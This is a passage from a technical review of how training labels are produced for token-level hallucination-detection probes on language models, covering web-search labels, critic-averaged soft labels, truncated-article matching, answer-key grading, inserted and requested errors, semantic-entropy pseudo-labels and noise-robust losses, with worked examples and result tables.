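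The span-max term also counts each span once, whatever its length, whereas in the token-wise sum a vague 25-token phrase has five times the influence of a five-token name.

Liang and Wang replace the maximum with a weighted average in which high-scoring tokens count most. If the weights are the odds, p/(1 − p), the example span scores 0.86 instead of 0.9, and all four tokens receive some of the training signal. Liang and Wang also exclude spans in which the language model's loss is very high, to reduce noise. This may remove some of the best examples, because high loss on the model's own token is one of the signs that Snel and Oh found at the start of hallucinated spans. The doubts about Liang and Wang's reported figures make it hard to tell whether either change helps. Prasad and colleagues avoid copying because their classification probe scores the span as a unit.

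Furumai and colleagues' method has the opposite effect to the span-max term. After scoring the tokens, it smooths the scores on the assumption that neighbouring tokens have the same label with probability 0.993. *Temporal Multi-Signal Fusion for Token-Level Hallucination Detection* reports a similar persistence in RAGTruth's human labels, where the token after a hallucinated one is also labelled hallucinated 90% of the time, compared with 0.6% after a correct one. This is partly because people mark whole phrases. Smoothing suits a tool that highlights passages for a reader, while a single high score is enough for deciding whether an entity is false.

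### Tokens outside every span

Every background token has the label 0 in the loss, although nobody has checked these labels. Most of them are right, since most background tokens are ordinary words. Training includes background tokens because the probe has to score every token when it is used, and a probe trained only on names and dates might give high scores to anything else.

The labels are wrong wherever the annotator overlooked an error or discarded a span that contained one. Obeso and colleagues rely on the low weight of background tokens to limit the damage, so that flagging an error the annotator missed increases the probe's loss only slightly. A score of 0.9 on such a token adds 2.3 to the token-wise term, compared with 23 on a token in a span marked as correct.

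The weighting also reduces the background tokens' share of an answer's total weight. If 200 of an answer's 1,000 tokens lie in spans, the other 800 would supply 80% of the total weight without any adjustment, but they supply 29% when span tokens get the tenfold weight.

Suppose the annotator catches four out of five false dates and leaves the fifth as background. With equal weights, the best score for the tokens of a false date would be 0.8. With the tenfold weight on marked tokens, it is 40/41, or about 0.98. The weight can't help with a type of error the annotator never marks, because all its tokens have the label 0. The tenfold weight also applies to wrong labels inside spans. In the invented biography of Marta Ellingsen, marking a teacher's name that is true but undocumented would push the probe the wrong way ten times as hard as missing an error.

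As ω approaches 1, the token-wise term disappears, and background tokens stop contributing to the loss. Late in training, missed errors therefore do almost no further harm, but the loss also does not prevent scores on ordinary words from rising. The AUC on long answers would not reveal such a rise, because Obeso and colleagues calculate it only over annotated spans. Their SimpleQA experiment is more sensitive to it, because a high score on any token made the model stop and decline to answer.

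### Soft labels from repeated critiques

When one annotator marks a span, every token gets a label of 0 or 1, even if the annotator would have marked a different span on another attempt. TokenHD instead produces soft labels, numbers between 0 and 1 that show how far the critics favour "hallucinated". It starts with two GPT-4o-mini solutions to each mathematical problem. Each critic reads the problem and the solution, without web search, and lists every passage that contains an error in fact, calculation or logic. Min, Pang and colleagues run each critic several times and average the results for each token.

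Averaging critiques can locate an error more precisely than any single critique. Suppose a solution says that a box holds 8 eggs, "so 7 boxes hold 54 eggs", when the answer is 56. One critique marks the whole phrase, two mark "7 boxes hold 54 eggs", and one marks only "54 eggs". The tokens of "54 eggs" then get the label 1, those of "7 boxes hold" get 0.75, and "so" gets 0.25. With the span-max term, the probe has to find the informative token during training, but here the labels already point to it because the critiques disagree about the edges of the span.

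Averaging the four critics equally would let the weaker ones make the labels worse, so Min, Pang and colleagues give each critic a weight, with the weights summing to 1. They choose the weights that minimise the squared difference between the combined labels and those of two stronger models, GPT-5 and o3, on a small held-out set. The stronger models are too expensive to label all the training data. The weights are about 0.60 for o4-mini, 0.30 for GPT-4.1, 0.09 for QwQ-32B and almost zero for DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B. Fitting them on two separate sets of problems gave nearly the same values.

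For example, if o4-mini marks a token in every critique, GPT-4.1 marks it in half of them and the other two never do, the weighted label is 0.60 + 0.15 = 0.75, while a plain average gives 0.375. Measured against labels from GPT-5 and o3, the combined labels had an F1 of 60 with a plain average and 78 with learned weights. With only the best two critics, the scores were 70 and 79, so the two weaker critics did not improve the weighted labels by this measure. Some of the improvement from weighting is expected, because the weights were fitted to agree with the same two models that supplied the reference labels.

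A detector trained on the combined labels still did better than one trained on o4-mini's labels alone. The combined labels include errors that o4-mini missed and GPT-4.1 found, although these errors have a lower value.

Mathematics also allows a check on the labels that biographies don't. A solution with a wrong final answer must contain an error, so Min, Pang and colleagues dropped any such solution in which the critics found none. They also dropped solutions in which no token's label reached 0.5, because the critics disagreed too much. This left about 49,000 solutions, to which they added a small number of fully correct ones. The filtering removes some missed errors that would otherwise train the detector as correct text, but it can't remove a solution in which the critics found one error and missed another.

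Tokens with high labels are rare, so TokenHD gives them more weight in the cross-entropy loss. In each solution, it multiplies the "hallucinated" term of the loss by the share of tokens whose label is at or below a threshold, and the "correct" term by the share above it. If 5% of tokens are above the threshold, the "hallucinated" term is multiplied by 0.95 and the "correct" term by 0.05. Min, Pang and colleagues found that this importance weighting improved detection on all four of their mathematical test sets.

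The weighting changes what the detector's scores mean, however. Without it, the best score for a token with the label 0.25 is 0.25. With weights of 0.95 and 0.05, the best score is (0.95 × 0.25) / (0.95 × 0.25 + 0.05 × 0.75), or about 0.86, which looks like near certainty even though only a quarter of the critics' opinion considers the token wrong. A higher label still leads to a higher score, but the score no longer estimates how divided the critics were.

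TokenHD's detector is a Qwen3 language model with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, not a probe. Min, Pang and colleagues fine-tuned it to read the text and score each token, and it outperforms most of the critics that labelled its training data. The labels could also train a probe, because they are attached to positions in the text. GPT-4o-mini's hidden states are not public, so the probe would have to read those of an open model processing the same solutions, or the critics would have to label an open model's own solutions. The method would be harder to apply to biographies. A critic can recheck a multiplication by reading it, but without a search it can check who taught a composer only from memory, and several critics may have the same gap in their knowledge.

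### Errors that do not belong to one entity

All these methods assume that an error can be located in specific words, but relational errors, which connect real things in a false way, often can't be. One span in the data of Obeso and colleagues reads "never ratified by the U.S. Senate due to opposition from Senator Henry Jackson". The Senate and the senator are both real. If the statement is false, the Senate may have ratified the treaty, it may have had another reason not to, or a different senator may have led the opposition. Each possibility would put the error on different words.

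Claude tends to mark the whole phrase, but it could also reasonably mark only the senator's name, as wrong in context, or mark nothing, because each name is correct on its own. Similar errors can therefore be labeled as a long false span, a short one, or background text with the label 0. Even when the whole phrase is marked, its early tokens may give the probe little evidence of an error, since "never ratified by the U.S. Senate" might be true on its own. The probe has the best chance of detecting a false connection at "Jackson", because the hidden state there reflects the whole phrase.

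These phrases make up many of the long spans. The median span has only 5 tokens, but a random sample of 50 spans includes one of 20 words about how a company tracks its production costs, with no name, date or number in it. Human annotators, like Claude, sometimes mark long spans. In RAGTruth, where people marked departures from a source, the median is also 5 tokens, the mean is 9.4, and 9% of spans have more than 20 tokens.

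The highest score is also less reliable in longer spans. If each token of a correct span had a 5% chance of scoring above the threshold, independently of the others, the probe would wrongly flag 23% of five-token spans and 49% of 13-token spans. The real difference is smaller because neighbouring tokens have similar hidden states. The span-max term also counteracts it by pushing down the highest score in every correct span.

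Obeso and colleagues found that the probe's AUC was broadly similar across types of entity, such as dates, people and organisations. They sorted the spans with a standard tool that recognises names, dates and quantities, so a relational phrase is counted under the type of whatever name or date it contains. The comparison gives no separate figure for relational errors.

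## Labels from texts and questions whose correct answer is already known

Annotating long answers with web search is expensive, and the search can miss evidence for a true statement. Researchers can skip the search when the correct content is already available, as in an encyclopedia article or a quiz answer key. A program or a small language model then only has to compare the target model's output with that content. This comparison costs little, but it only tests whether the output matches the stored text, and a true statement does not always match.

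### Cutting an article just before a name

*Unsupervised Real-Time Hallucination Detection based on the Internal States* (Su, Wang and colleagues, 2024) describes MIND, a four-step method in which a model continues Wikipedia articles.

1. A program takes a high-quality Wikipedia article and finds the entities in it with a standard name-recognition tool.
2. It picks one entity at random and cuts the article just before it. The entity has to come after the article's first sentence and cannot open a sentence, presumably because almost anything could follow at those points.
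3. The target model continues the text. The program keeps the continuation up to the end of its first sentence, along with the hidden states.
4. If the continuation begins with the article's entity, it gets the label 0. If the entity appears nowhere in the continuation, it gets the label 1.

Suppose the invented composer Marta Ellingsen had an article with the sentence "She grew up in Bergen", and the cut fell before "Bergen".

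| Continuation | Label | Is the label right? |
|---|---|---|
| "Trondheim, the daughter of a priest." | 1 | Yes, the town is wrong |
| "Norway's second-largest city." | 1 | No, that city is Bergen |
| "a village and moved to Bergen at six." | None | The rule covers only continuations that begin with the entity or omit it |
| "Bergen, where her father led the orchestra." | 0 | Only for the town, since nobody checked the father |

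The second row shows the method's main weakness. A continuation can be true and still differ from the article because it describes the entity, uses another name for it or gives a different fact. The fourth row shows the opposite error. MIND trains on the hidden state of the last token, so an invented detail at the end of the sentence would count as correct if the sentence began with the right town. A token-level probe could avoid this by training only on the tokens of the first entity, the only part the comparison covers.

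The labels may also partly measure whether the model has memorized the wording. Language models are commonly trained on Wikipedia, so a model may begin with the right name because it has learned the passage itself. A classifier could then learn to tell recited text from newly composed text, which is not quite the same as telling true from false.

The classifier is a small neural network. With Llama-2-13B-Chat as the target model, its accuracy on new examples labelled in the same automatic way was between 0.65 and 0.72, depending on which layers and tokens it read. Accuracy levelled off at about 4,000 training examples.

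In a stricter test, Su and colleagues had six models continue other Wikipedia articles, and annotators checked each sentence against Wikipedia and Google. The test set includes only the sentences on which two annotators agreed, about 3,400 in all, and more than 40% of these were hallucinated. The scores from MIND's classifier had a correlation of 0.43 to 0.52 with the human labels, depending on the model. The best competing method, which compares several answers sampled from the model, reached 0.31 to 0.41 and took about 15 seconds per response, compared with 0.05 seconds for MIND.

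Su and colleagues also report AUCs of 0.60 to 0.88 for single sentences, but these are hard to interpret. The values are highest for the models that made the fewest errors, although an AUC shouldn't depend on how common errors are. On Llama-2-13B-Chat, one competing method has a correlation close to zero (−0.05) but an "AUC" of 0.27. A true AUC would be near 0.5. Comparing methods on the same model is safer than reading these values as AUCs.

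MIND works best when each model gets its own labels. For Llama-2-7B-Chat, the correlation was 0.49 with training text the model wrote itself, 0.38 with text from its base version, and 0.24 with text from OPT-7B, an unrelated model. Obeso and colleagues found a much smaller drop when reusing web-search labels across models. Needing separate labels is less of a problem for MIND, since producing a label takes only the computing time for a short continuation.

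### Grading answers against an answer key

Quiz questions come with a stored answer, and the simplest way to grade a model's reply is string matching, which checks whether the reply contains that answer. *HalluCounter* (Urlana, Kanumolu and colleagues, 2025) tested this on 500 replies that three experts had graded. String matching agreed with the experts on 69.4% of the replies, while three language models given the question, the stored answer and the reply agreed on 89.4% to 89.8%. A stored answer also makes grading easier for people. On a larger set, agreement among the three experts was 0.83 on a scale where 1 is full agreement, much higher than among the annotators who marked unfaithful text for CH-Wang and colleagues.

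Obeso and colleagues use a language model to grade answers to TriviaQA questions. The target model answers each question five times at temperature 1.0. They keep a question only if all five answers are right or all five are wrong, and then balance the two groups. They label a single span, the entity that answers the question. This produced 2,000 short training answers for Llama-3.1-8B and 1,000 for Llama-3.3-70B.

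The filter removes questions that the model answers inconsistently. If the model answers a question correctly with probability p, the filter keeps that question with probability p⁵ + (1 − p)⁵.

| Chance of a right answer | All five right | All five wrong | Dropped |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 77% | 0% | 23% |
| 90% | 59% | 0% | 41% |
| 70% | 17% | 0.2% | 83% |
| 50% | 3% | 3% | 94% |
| 10% | 0% | 59% | 41% |

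This removes most of the lucky guesses and occasional slips, so a label of 0 nearly always means that the model reliably gives the right answer.

The filter also protects against random grading errors. If the grader is wrong on one answer in ten, independently each time, a question that the model always answers correctly has a 41% chance of being dropped but only a 1 in 100,000 chance of getting the wrong label. However, the filter can miss errors that repeat across answers. If the stored answer is out of date or lacks a common alternative name, the grader may reject all five correct answers, and the question then passes the filter with the wrong label.

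With this filter, the probe never trains on the uncertain cases in between, where a warning would often be useful. Obeso and colleagues apply the same filter to their test questions, so the probes' high AUCs on TriviaQA were measured without the hardest cases. Simple methods also do well on these questions. On Llama-3.1-8B, the entropy of the next token had an AUC of 0.94, slightly better than the linear probe's 0.92.

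A researcher can keep the questions that the model answers correctly only some of the time and use its error rate on each as a soft label. If the model gets three of five answers right, the label is 0.4. *Pre-Generation Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models via Soft-Target Attention Probing* (2026) trains probes on these labels to estimate, before the model answers, how likely it is to be wrong. These probes did consistently better than probes trained on binary labels on open-ended questions, but the advantage shrank on questions whose answers vary little.

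### Several weak signals at once

Weak supervision means training on labels that are easy to produce but known to be imperfect, often from more than one source. *Weakly Supervised Distillation of Hallucination Signals into Transformer Representations* (Salehmohamed, Thakkar and colleagues, 2026) applied it to SQuAD v2, which pairs short Wikipedia passages with questions, some of them unanswerable from the passage. Llama-2-7B answered each question with the passage in its prompt, so the labels concern unfaithfulness to the passage.

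Each answer gets two labels. A program assigns the first, which is 0 if the answer contains a stored answer or, failing that, if vectors representing the meaning of the two texts have a cosine similarity of at least 0.72. For a question that the passage cannot answer, the label is 0 only if the model declined, which the program recognises from phrases such as "cannot determine". All other answers get the label 1. The second label comes from a judge, Mistral-7B-Instruct, which reads the passage, the question and the model's answer and decides whether the passage fully supports the answer.

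The dataset stores both labels, but Salehmohamed and colleagues trained their probes only on the judge's label. They describe a weighted average of the two but did not try it. The results therefore show how well a probe can learn to predict the labels assigned by one seven-billion-parameter model. Salehmohamed and colleagues suggest that people could check the cases where the two labels disagree, but leave that to later work.

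The dataset has about 15,000 answers, although the stated 10,500 for training and 5,000 for testing add up to 15,500. For each answer, it includes the hidden states of all 32 layers at up to 96 token positions, which take up about 25 megabytes. A small network that reads the average of all these hidden states had an AUC of 0.74 on the test set. The best of five probes, a transformer that processes each layer's tokens and then combines the layers, had an AUC of 0.86 and an accuracy of 0.80.

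On the same test set, similarity to the stored answer had an AUC of only 0.41 against the judge's labels, or 0.59 with the direction of the score reversed. This weak relationship raises doubts about the labels, since both signals should show whether an answer is right. Part of the mismatch comes from unanswerable questions, which have no stored answer to compare with, and part comes from answers that were close to the stored one but added something the passage doesn't support. The judge's label is probably better for answers with such additions, but it covers the whole answer and does not locate the addition.

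### Short answers do not replace long ones

Obeso and colleagues tested whether short answers, which are much easier to label than long ones, are enough to train a probe that works on long answers. They trained linear probes on Llama-3.1-8B, three for each amount of data. On long answers, probes trained only on the short answers in TriviaQA scored about 0.10 AUC lower than probes trained on long answers. Training on more short examples improved them, but the gap remained at every training size. On TriviaQA, probes trained only on long answers came within 0.05 AUC of the TriviaQA-trained probes.

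Obeso and colleagues attribute this asymmetry to differences between the two kinds of text. A trivia answer contains one entity, directly after the question. In a long answer, the probe has to judge dozens of entities, each after different text that may already contain errors. The unanimity filter may add to the gap, because a long answer also includes details that the model would get right only some of the time.

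Probes trained on long answers do not always work well on other longer texts, however. *A Robust Evaluation of Probe Robustness* (2026) tested Obeso and colleagues' released probes on three datasets with average answers of 21 to 54 words, and they did about as well as guessing. Two of these datasets, XSum and CNN, consist of news summaries, where an error is usually a departure from the article. The kind of error, rather than the length of the text, therefore probably explains part of the failure.

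### Errors inserted into correct text

With trivia questions and cut articles, the researcher has to wait for the model to make a mistake. Another approach is to insert mistakes into correct text. *From Twisted Facts to Rogue Agents* (2026), which presents a benchmark built this way, explains that the errors models make by themselves are infrequent, unpredictable, different from model to model, and costly to annotate. An inserted error is traceable, so its exact span is known.

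Zhou, Neubig and colleagues used the idea early to detect machine translations and summaries that are unfaithful to their source. In *Detecting Hallucinated Content in Conditional Neural Sequence Generation* (2020), they take a correct sentence and remove words at random, up to 60% for translation and 40% for summaries. BART, a language model trained to restore damaged text, fills the gaps without seeing the source, so it often writes something plausible but wrong. A program then finds the smallest set of edits that turns the new sentence back into the original, and every word it has to replace or delete gets the label 1.

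For example, "She grew up in Bergen and studied with Per Dahl" might become "She grew up in Oslo and learned from Per Dahl". The program would correctly mark "Oslo", but it would also mark "learned from", which means nearly the same as "studied with". Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that such labels are sometimes wrong, but found them good enough for training.

Their detectors are language models that read the source and the output as text, not probes. On real output that people labelled word by word, the detectors' F1 was between 55 and 66 (out of 100) for four summarisation systems. For translation, it was 66 on one system and 42 on another that made fewer errors. Simple checks, such as whether a word of the summary appears in the article, reached at most 64. The detectors also marked too many words in summaries. For one system, they marked 49% of the words as hallucinated, while people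 marked 38%.

Inserted errors may not resemble the errors that models make. *Fact over Fiction* (2026), a study of Sinhala-to-English translation, cites Guerreiro and colleagues (2023), who argue that inserted errors are fundamentally different from real translation hallucinations. Real hallucinations include translations that repeat a phrase over and over and translations unrelated to the source, and replacing a few words in a good sentence produces neither.

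CH-Wang and colleagues measured the effect of this difference on probes. They collected organic hallucinations, which Llama-2-13B produced on its own, and synthetic ones for the same three tasks. For news summaries, they used an existing set in which people had edited correct summaries to make them wrong. For dialogue and restaurant descriptions, they changed the source instead of the response. In one example, the response calls Elvis one of the most famous musicians of the 20th century. The source originally called him one of the century's "most significant cultural icons", and was changed to call him one of its least well-known musicians. ChatGPT proposed the changes for the dialogues, but people had to correct so many that CH-Wang and colleagues called the process inefficient in hindsight.

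The table gives the F1 for deciding whether a response contains any hallucination. The last row is a baseline that guesses at random, with the probability of guessing "hallucination" chosen to maximize its F1 on organic responses.

| Trained on | Tested on | News summaries | Dialogue | Restaurants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Organic | Organic | 0.75 | 0.94 | 0.90 |
| Synthetic | Organic | 0.66 | 0.83 | 0.71 |
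| Organic | Synthetic | 0.17 | 0.90 | 0.94 |
| Synthetic | Synthetic | 0.86 | 0.95 | 0.99 |
| Weighted coin | Organic | 0.43 | 0.79 | 0.71 |

Probes trained on synthetic errors did very well on other synthetic errors but considerably worse on organic ones. On organic errors, they did no better than chance for restaurants, slightly better than chance for dialogue, and clearly better than chance only for news summaries, although they had fewer training examples there than the probes trained on organic errors.

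Probes trained on organic errors mostly detected synthetic ones well. The exception was a score of 0.17 on news summaries, which CH-Wang and colleagues think may be because the editors of those summaries followed different instructions. The sentences in the synthetic responses came from the original datasets or from an editor, and Llama-2-13B only processed them, so its hidden states may lack signals that arise when the model itself chooses a wrong word.

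*HalluPeer* (2026) provides some evidence on the other side. Its detectors were trained only on errors that a language model had inserted into scientific peer reviews. In 1,161 real reviews, where people had found 20 errors, the best detector caught all 20 but also wrongly flagged 22.1% of the reviews without errors. With about 250 false alarms, only about 7% of the flagged reviews contained an error. The result is weak evidence about probes, because the detectors read text and the 20 errors came from human reviewers, but it suggests that inserted errors can teach a detector something useful for screening. Changing the model that inserted the errors made little difference to the scores, which suggests that the detectors had not just learned one model's writing habits.

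Researchers can create conditions that make a model's own errors likely, instead of waiting for errors or inserting them. *Mycelium* (2026), a review of hallucination benchmarks, calls the resulting data semi-natural. Its example is the dataset of Rykov and colleagues, who withheld the passages needed to answer the questions. MIND's use of truncated articles seems to fit too. *Mycelium* warns that performance on fully synthetic data doesn't necessarily carry over to natural errors.

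### Errors written on request

A researcher can also ask a language model to write wrong answers. HaluEval, a widely used benchmark, contains answers that ChatGPT was told to get wrong. *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection* (Chen, Padmanabhan and colleagues, 2026) compares it with two datasets of naturally occurring errors labelled by people, RAGTruth and the paper's own TRIVIA+. All three datasets contain answers to questions that come with reference text. For TRIVIA+, Chen and colleagues used stored answers more cautiously, as a filter. They selected questions where a large model's answer shared few words with the stored one, then had people judge whether each answer was unfaithful to the reference text.

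A detector based on Mistral-7B was fine-tuned on each benchmark's own training examples and compared with a judge, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, that had no training on the task.

| Benchmark | Kind of error | Judge, F1 | Fine-tuned detector, F1 | Fine-tuned detector, accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HaluEval | Written on request | 0.825 | 0.996 | 0.996 |
| RAGTruth | Organic | 0.617 | 0.671 | 0.874 |
| TRIVIA+ | Organic | 0.694 | 0.663 | 0.727 |

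Errors make up half of HaluEval but only about a third of the other two sets, and F1 tends to be lower when errors are rarer. This explains some of the gap, but accuracy is also lower on those two sets.

The detector probably does so well on HaluEval because it learned to recognise how ChatGPT writes when it has to invent a wrong answer. The judge, which has to compare the answer with the reference text, is far from perfect on HaluEval. Fine-tuning raised F1 there by 0.17, compared with 0.05 on RAGTruth and a small loss on TRIVIA+. When Chen and colleagues plotted vector representations of the answers, the requested errors in HaluEval were separate from the correct answers, while organic errors were mixed in with them.

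A probe trained on requested errors could take the same shortcut, and a test on more examples from the same source wouldn't reveal it. The labels can also be wrong, because a model may fail to produce an error when told to, and the supposedly correct answers may contain errors the model made on its own. *Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution* (2025) recommends tuning a detector on one dataset, such as SQuAD, and testing it on another, such as RAGTruth. It also recommends comparing the detector with naive classifiers that use only superficial features of the training set. If such a classifier scores nearly as well as the probe, the probe's score is weak evidence that it detects errors.

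## Labels from a model's agreement with itself

Answer keys and encyclopedia articles cover only part of what a model writes about. For the rest, a researcher can ask the target model the same question several times and compare the answers. A model tends to repeat a fact it has learned, but when it invents a detail, the detail tends to change from one answer to the next. *Semantic Entropy Probes* (Kossen, Han and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a model asked for the capital of France, which answers "Paris" every time if it has learned the fact and might answer "Naples", "Rome" and "Berlin" if it hasn't. Disagreement between the answers can therefore serve as a pseudo-label, a label based on an indirect signal instead of a check of the facts.

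### Semantic entropy

Comparing the answers as strings would not work, because "Paris" and "It's Paris" differ but mean the same. In 2023, Lorenz Kuhn, Yarin Gal and Sebastian Farquhar proposed semantic entropy, which measures how widely the samples spread over different meanings. A language model compares the answers in pairs, and two answers belong to the same cluster if each implies the other. If cluster c contains a share p_c of the samples, the semantic entropy is

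H = −Σ p_c log p_c

For example, suppose a model answers ten times when asked in which year the invented composer Marta Ellingsen began composing.

| Answer | Samples | Share p | −p log p |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1931 | 6 | 0.6 | 0.306 |
| 1934 | 3 | 0.3 | 0.361 |
| 1929 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.230 |
| Sum | 10 | 1.0 | 0.898 |

The entropy would be 0 if all ten answers agreed and log 10, or 2.303, if all ten differed. *Evaluating Escalation Signals for LLM Routing* (2026) divides the entropy by this maximum so that scores from different numbers of samples can be compared. Here, that gives 0.39.

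Every sampled answer to a question gets the same entropy score. If the right year is 1934, three of the ten samples are correct, but they have the same entropy as the seven wrong ones. A label based on entropy therefore shows whether the model was unsure at this point, regardless of whether its answer is true.

### Probes that predict semantic entropy

Computing semantic entropy for every user's question would require generating about ten extra answers per question. Kossen and colleagues computed it only for training questions, then trained linear probes to predict it from a single hidden state. For each training question, they had the target model write one answer by always choosing the most likely token, and stored the hidden states. They then had the model write ten more answers at temperature 1 and computed the entropy from those. The questions came from four question-answering datasets,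 but the method doesn't need the datasets' reference answers.

To get binary labels, Kossen and colleagues split the entropies into a low and a high group at the threshold that minimises the sum of squared distances between each entropy and the mean of its group. Suppose six questions have entropies of 0, 0, 0.33, 0.90, 1.47 and 1.70. A cut between 0.33 and 0.90 gives a sum of 0.41, and a cut between 0.90 and 1.47 gives 0.57, so the question about Ellingsen, with an entropy of 0.90, counts as high. In a set of harder questions, the best cut could lie above 0.90, and the same ten answers would be labelled "low".

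The exact entropy cutoff made little difference, as splitting the questions into equal halves worked almost as well. Soft labels did not improve the early results. For sentence-length answers, Kossen and colleagues found that dropping training questions between the 55th and 80th percentiles of entropy helped slightly. This removes doubtful cases, much as the five-sample unanimity filter does for trivia questions.

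The probes read either the last token of the question, before the model has written anything, or the last token of the answer. They predicted the high or low label with an AUC between 0.7 and 0.95 from the answer token, depending on the model and dataset, and did slightly worse from the question token.

Some of the probes' success may come from the form of the question. The biomedical dataset BioASQ has many yes-no questions, which tend to have low entropy because few different answers are possible. Kossen and colleagues think a probe can get a high AUC on BioASQ just by recognising these questions. Another of their experiments gives better evidence that the probes track uncertainty. Adding a passage that contained the answer reduced Llama-2-7B's entropy on TriviaQA from 1.84 to 0.50. The probe's predictions fell too, although it had never trained on questions with passages.

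Kossen and colleagues compared these entropy-trained probes with linear probes trained on whether each answer was correct. When the test questions came from the same dataset as the training questions, the two kinds were about equal at detecting wrong answers, with the entropy-trained probes between 0.02 AUC worse and 0.03 better, depending on the model. On questions from other datasets, the entropy-trained probes were better by 0.02 to 0.11 AUC.

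One explanation is that an accuracy-trained probe partly learns which subjects in its training set the model gets wrong, and this doesn't carry over to other questions. Uncertainty may also be easier to read from hidden states, since it is a property of the model itself. A third possible explanation is that the accuracy labels for short answers were crude, because they came from word overlap with a stored answer. Computing semantic entropy directly from ten samples detected more errors than either probe.

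These probes give one label per answer. Even the "long" answers in the experiment are single sentences of about 100 characters. *When Uncertainty Isn't Enough* (2026) applies the method to computer programs and groups the samples by what the programs do, but still assigns one high or low label to each output.

### Resampling from just before an entity

A researcher can label a single detail in a long answer by cutting the answer just before the detail and having the target model continue from there several times. Obeso and colleagues did this to get a baseline score for their probes. In the sentence "She grew up in Bergen, began composing in 1931 and studied with Per Dahl", the cut for the date comes after "composing in". The model writes ten continuations, each up to twice as long as the original span. GPT-4.1 decides which pairs imply each other, and the entropy of the resulting clusters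 is the span's score. A threshold would turn this score into a label for the span's tokens.

The table shows how well the score separated hallucinated spans from correct ones, compared with linear probes trained mostly on web-search labels. On TriviaQA, the model answers the whole question ten times.

| Test set | Semantic entropy, Llama-3.1-8B | Semantic entropy, Llama-3.3-70B | Linear probe, Llama-3.1-8B | Linear probe, Llama-3.3-70B |
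|---|---|---|---|---|
| LongFact | 0.72 | 0.71 | 0.85 | 0.87 |
| LongFact++ | 0.71 | 0.68 | 0.87 | 0.89 |
| HealthBench | 0.65 | 0.60 | 0.86 | 0.87 |
| TriviaQA | 0.91 | 0.81 | 0.92 | 0.95 |

An AUC of 0.71 would make for poor labels. On LongFact, at the threshold that flags 10% of the correct spans, the 70B model's score flags 39% of the hallucinated ones. If 300 of 1,000 spans were hallucinated, the labels would miss 183 of them and mark 70 correct spans as hallucinated. That makes 253 wrong labels, compared with 300 if every span were labelled as correct. The real number might be somewhat lower, because Obeso and colleagues measured the AUC against Claude's labels, which contain errors.

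Resampling may work worse on long text partly because each continuation follows everything the model has already written. If the model invents a date in its first paragraph, it may repeat the date in every continuation of the third. The number of clusters can also rise with length. *Beyond Semantic Entropy* (2025) reports a rank correlation of 0.83 between the number of clusters and the average answer length for Llama-3.1-8B's answers to SQuAD questions. When every sample forms its own cluster, the entropy is the same for every question. Obeso and colleagues allow longer continuations for longer spans, so a long phrase may get a high score whether it is true or false.

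The method avoids web searches but needs a lot of computation. An answer with 65 checkable details requires 650 continuations and as many as 2,925 comparisons between pairs of them. The extra sampling did not improve on the entropy of the next token, which takes almost no computation and had AUCs of 0.74 and 0.71 on LongFact for the two models.

Another way to handle long text is to split it into claims. *SeSE* (2025) describes a procedure in which, for each claim, a language model writes several questions that the claim could answer, and the target model generates new answers to them. The claim's score is the entropy of the answers to each question, averaged over the questions, with the original claim counted as one of the answers. But these scores apply to rewritten claims, which someone would have to map back to the tokens.

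Very little published work trains token-level probes on consistency labels. Liang and Wang trained their probes on web-search labels and used uncertainty scores only for comparison. The most similar work is TokenHD, in which Min, Pang and colleagues average several critiques by the same critic. The resulting labels measure how consistently the critic finds an error, not how consistently the target model repeats a detail.

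### A model's confidence in a statement as a soft label

A researcher can ask a model whether a statement is true and use its stated confidence as a soft label, instead of sampling many answers. Srey, Wu and Luu (2025) describe a method of this kind, called IRIS, in *Unsupervised Hallucination Detection by Inspecting Reasoning Processes*. They gave each statement to Llama-3.1-8B and asked it to reason step by step before answering "true" or "false". They stored the hidden state at the last token of this response. The model also gave the probability, between 0 and 1, that the statement was correct. They then trained a small neural network to predict this probability from the hidden state. In IRIS a label of 1 means true, the reverse of the convention for the probes described so far.

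Unlike MIND's entity matching, checking a model's agreement with itself can correctly label a true statement that differs from the Wikipedia article. Srey and colleagues give the example that Marie Curie was the first woman to win a Davy Medal, which a model that has learned the fact can recognise as true.

The stated confidence is often wrong, so Srey and colleagues changed the training loss in two ways. The first change, soft bootstrapping, replaces the label with a mixture of the label and the probe's current prediction:

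t = β × label + (1 − β) × prediction

Suppose a true statement has a confidence label of 0.1, but the probe predicts 0.8 because the hidden state resembles those of other true statements. With β = 0.8, the target becomes 0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.8, or 0.24. The wrong label then lowers the prediction less, but if the target stays fixed during each update, the gradient of ordinary cross-entropy is exactly 20% smaller on every example, including those with correct labels. Bootstrapping alone therefore does little to single out the wrong labels.

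The second change adds reverse cross-entropy, which swaps the roles of the target t and the prediction p:

cross-entropy = −[t log p + (1 − t) log(1 − p)]

reverse cross-entropy = −[p log t + (1 − p) log(1 − t)]

The table shows both penalties for a target of 0.1, without bootstrapping.

| Probe's prediction | Cross-entropy | Reverse cross-entropy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 1.47 | 1.86 |
| 0.99 | 4.15 | 2.28 |
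| 0.9999 | 8.29 | 2.30 |

Cross-entropy grows without limit as the probe disagrees more confidently with the label, so a few wrong labels can have a large influence. Reverse cross-entropy levels off at −log 0.1, or 2.30. *Symmetric Cross Entropy for Robust Learning with Noisy Labels* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2019) proposed combining the two after finding that models trained with ordinary cross-entropy fit wrong labels in easy classes and learn too little about hard ones. *Symmetric Reinforcement Learning Loss for Robust Learning on Diverse Tasks* (2024) notes that reverse cross-entropy is not enough by itself because models trained with it learn too slowly.

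Srey and colleagues found that both changes improved accuracy, but accuracy fell considerably when the reverse term had more weight than the ordinary one. The table compares IRIS with the best of the other methods that used Llama-3.1-8B without truth labels, and with the same network trained on true labels. GPT-4o, a much larger commercial model, can also judge the statements without truth labels, and it was more accurate than IRIS on all three sets, at 91.0%, 75.6% and 69.6%.

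| Test set | Best other Llama-3.1-8B method without truth labels | IRIS | Same network, true labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| True-False (short factual statements) | 87.5% | 90.4% | 91.3% |
| HaluEval2 (ChatGPT's answers to hard questions) | 66.0% | 70.6% | 76.7% |
| HELM (six models' continuations of Wikipedia articles) | 62.1% | 68.4% | 77.8% |

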